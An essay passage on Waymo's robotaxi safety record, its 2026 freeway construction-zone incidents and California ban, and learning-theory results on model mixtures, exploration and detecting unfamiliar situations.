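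For a fair comparison, Waymo measures its cars against human drivers in the same counties, gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, and adjusts for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. None of the cities in the comparison gets significant snow, so the results provide little evidence of how its cars would do in a blizzard. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* notes that the comparison also excludes freeways.

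An independent study supports the main result. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. A single average can hide large differences between places, even inside the declared domain. The rate of all crashes that a person would typically report to the police was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

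Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics think comparisons with average drivers mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking, because many people drive old cars or get distracted. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the software drives better than a careful person in a new car, but it doesn't change how many crashes the robotaxis had compared with the drivers on those roads.

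### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes the company's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, as saying "the edge cases are different" on freeways. A director of software engineering named construction and police activity among the differences.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It stopped freeway rides, updated the software and began resuming the rides on 25 June.

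On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered another construction zone, on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. The DMV banned the company's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). The company says there were no injuries or collisions in the construction-zone incidents. Its cars can't return to the state's freeways until it shows that they can safely handle construction zones and emergency vehicles (Los Angeles Times, *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, 2026).

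The ban doesn't contradict the 82% reduction, because that comparison leaves out freeways. A good record on city streets doesn't show that the same software is ready for freeways, even though both kinds of road have lanes, signs and other cars.

The ban also shows that some limits are easier to enforce than others. A company can use a map to keep its cars off freeways and away from planned roadworks, and a weather forecast to stop them before a storm. But if workers put out cones without notice, a car can follow a rule against entering construction zones only if it detects the cones and recognises that they mark one.

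### A thousand kinds of rare event

Many critics of driverless cars argue that no real domain is closed, because some rare event will always surprise its designers. Waymo's record gives them plenty of examples, all from cities where the company had chosen to operate. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists flooded streets, a power cut and Fourth of July fireworks as well as the freeway incidents. Waymo's cars also passed stopped school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records 12 citations for this in less than two months of 2025, but no collisions.

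Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of rare event, and each happens on average once in 100 million miles. A fleet that drives 270 million miles would encounter about 2,700 rare events. But about 67 of the kinds would not have happened at all, and most of the others would have happened only a few times. Engineers would have very little data about how their cars handle any particular kind, even with a lot of data about rare events in general. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that combined safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down such cases.

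Koopman's concern is well founded, since a few cars driving past cones hardly affect an injury rate measured over hundreds of millions of miles. But it isn't a reason to give up declared domains. Excluding snow removes many difficult situations, even if it leaves others that nobody has thought of. A car designed for every road would meet all the surprises of the smaller domain and others too. The argument is better evidence that a car needs a safe response to things it doesn't recognise, in addition to whatever its engineers have taught it about particular events.

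### Hedging between narrow and wide classes

Designers who aren't sure which assumption is true can give an agent several models and let the data decide. In prediction, this is cheap. By the same argument as for Solomonoff's method, a mixture that starts with equal weights on $M$ models has a total log loss that is at most

$$\log_2 M$$

bits more than that of the best model. With 1,024 models the extra loss is at most 10 bits, however long the data continue and even if all the models are false.

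Designers who don't know in advance whether the world is simple can hedge between a narrow class of models and a wide one. Giving each class half the weight raises the limit on the loss by only one bit. Suppose there are four simple models and a million complicated ones. The mixture then loses at most 3 bits compared with the best simple model and about 21 compared with the best complicated one. Using only the right group would lower these limits to 2 bits and about 20.

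This doesn't carry over to agents that see only the results of their own actions. For a fixed number of actions, an agent designed for a class of $N$ policies can keep its regret after $T$ choices to about $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Ideally, an agent given a small class inside a large one would meet the small class's bound when the best policy is in the small class, and the large class's bound otherwise. Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can do this in general, even when rewards are drawn at random with probabilities that never change. An agent that covers both classes has to do worse on at least one of them than an agent designed for that class, and running it for longer doesn't remove the extra regret.

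The difficulty comes from exploration. Suppose all of a robot's simple policies avoid the cellar, but some complicated ones go there after certain sensor readings. To find out whether a complicated policy is better, the robot has to visit the cellar, and if the simple policies were right, each visit loses reward. A predictor can check the complicated models without acting on them.

Designers can also keep one model and allow for its errors. Lattimore and colleagues show that LinUCB, a standard optimistic algorithm, can fail when its linear model is slightly wrong, and they correct it by adjusting how much it explores. But their correction requires designers to know the size of the error in advance.

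### Noticing an unfamiliar situation

An agent with a narrow model can instead watch for signs that the model is wrong and switch to something more general. Lattimore and colleagues describe earlier work on this approach for a choice among $k$ actions. If the agent can cheaply test whether the rewards really are linear in the $d$ features, it can keep its regret after $n$ choices to about

$$\min\left(d, \sqrt{k}\right)\sqrt{n}.$$

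An agent that ignores the features and learns about each of the $k$ actions separately has a regret of about $\sqrt{kn}$ over $n$ rounds. With 40 features and 10,000 actions, that is $100\sqrt{n}$, compared with $40\sqrt{n}$ for an agent that uses the features. The agent that uses the features therefore gets most of the benefit of the assumption without relying on it completely.

Such tests are harder on a road. Suppose one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector flags 99% of unfamiliar scenes but also 1% of ordinary ones. In a million scenes, it gives 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If the car stopped at every alarm, it would repeatedly hold up traffic, so its first response has to be less disruptive, such as slowing down. That is worthwhile if a mistake in an unfamiliar scene would do more than about 100 times as much harm as slowing down.

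Waymo's changes in June 2026 followed this approach. The new software slows a car when it detects a possible construction zone, and the company made it easier for remote staff to help a car that enters one. The November incidents show that these changes weren't enough, but they don't show which part failed. If a car doesn't detect anything unusual, it won't slow down or call for help.

Some failures give no warning. Polly's view of a hanging shelf would have resembled plain floor, so a detector of unusual images might have missed the problem. In CoinRun, a detector could easily register that the coin had moved, but the agent would still need more information, such as an instruction from a person, to work out whether it should go to the coin or the wall.

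A fallback also has to work in the situation that triggers it. Horswill's proposal to put a slow general system beside a fast specialised one works if the robot can wait in a corridor while the slow system computes a response. A car on a freeway has to keep moving safely during that time. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can take over when a car encounters cones it can't interpret.
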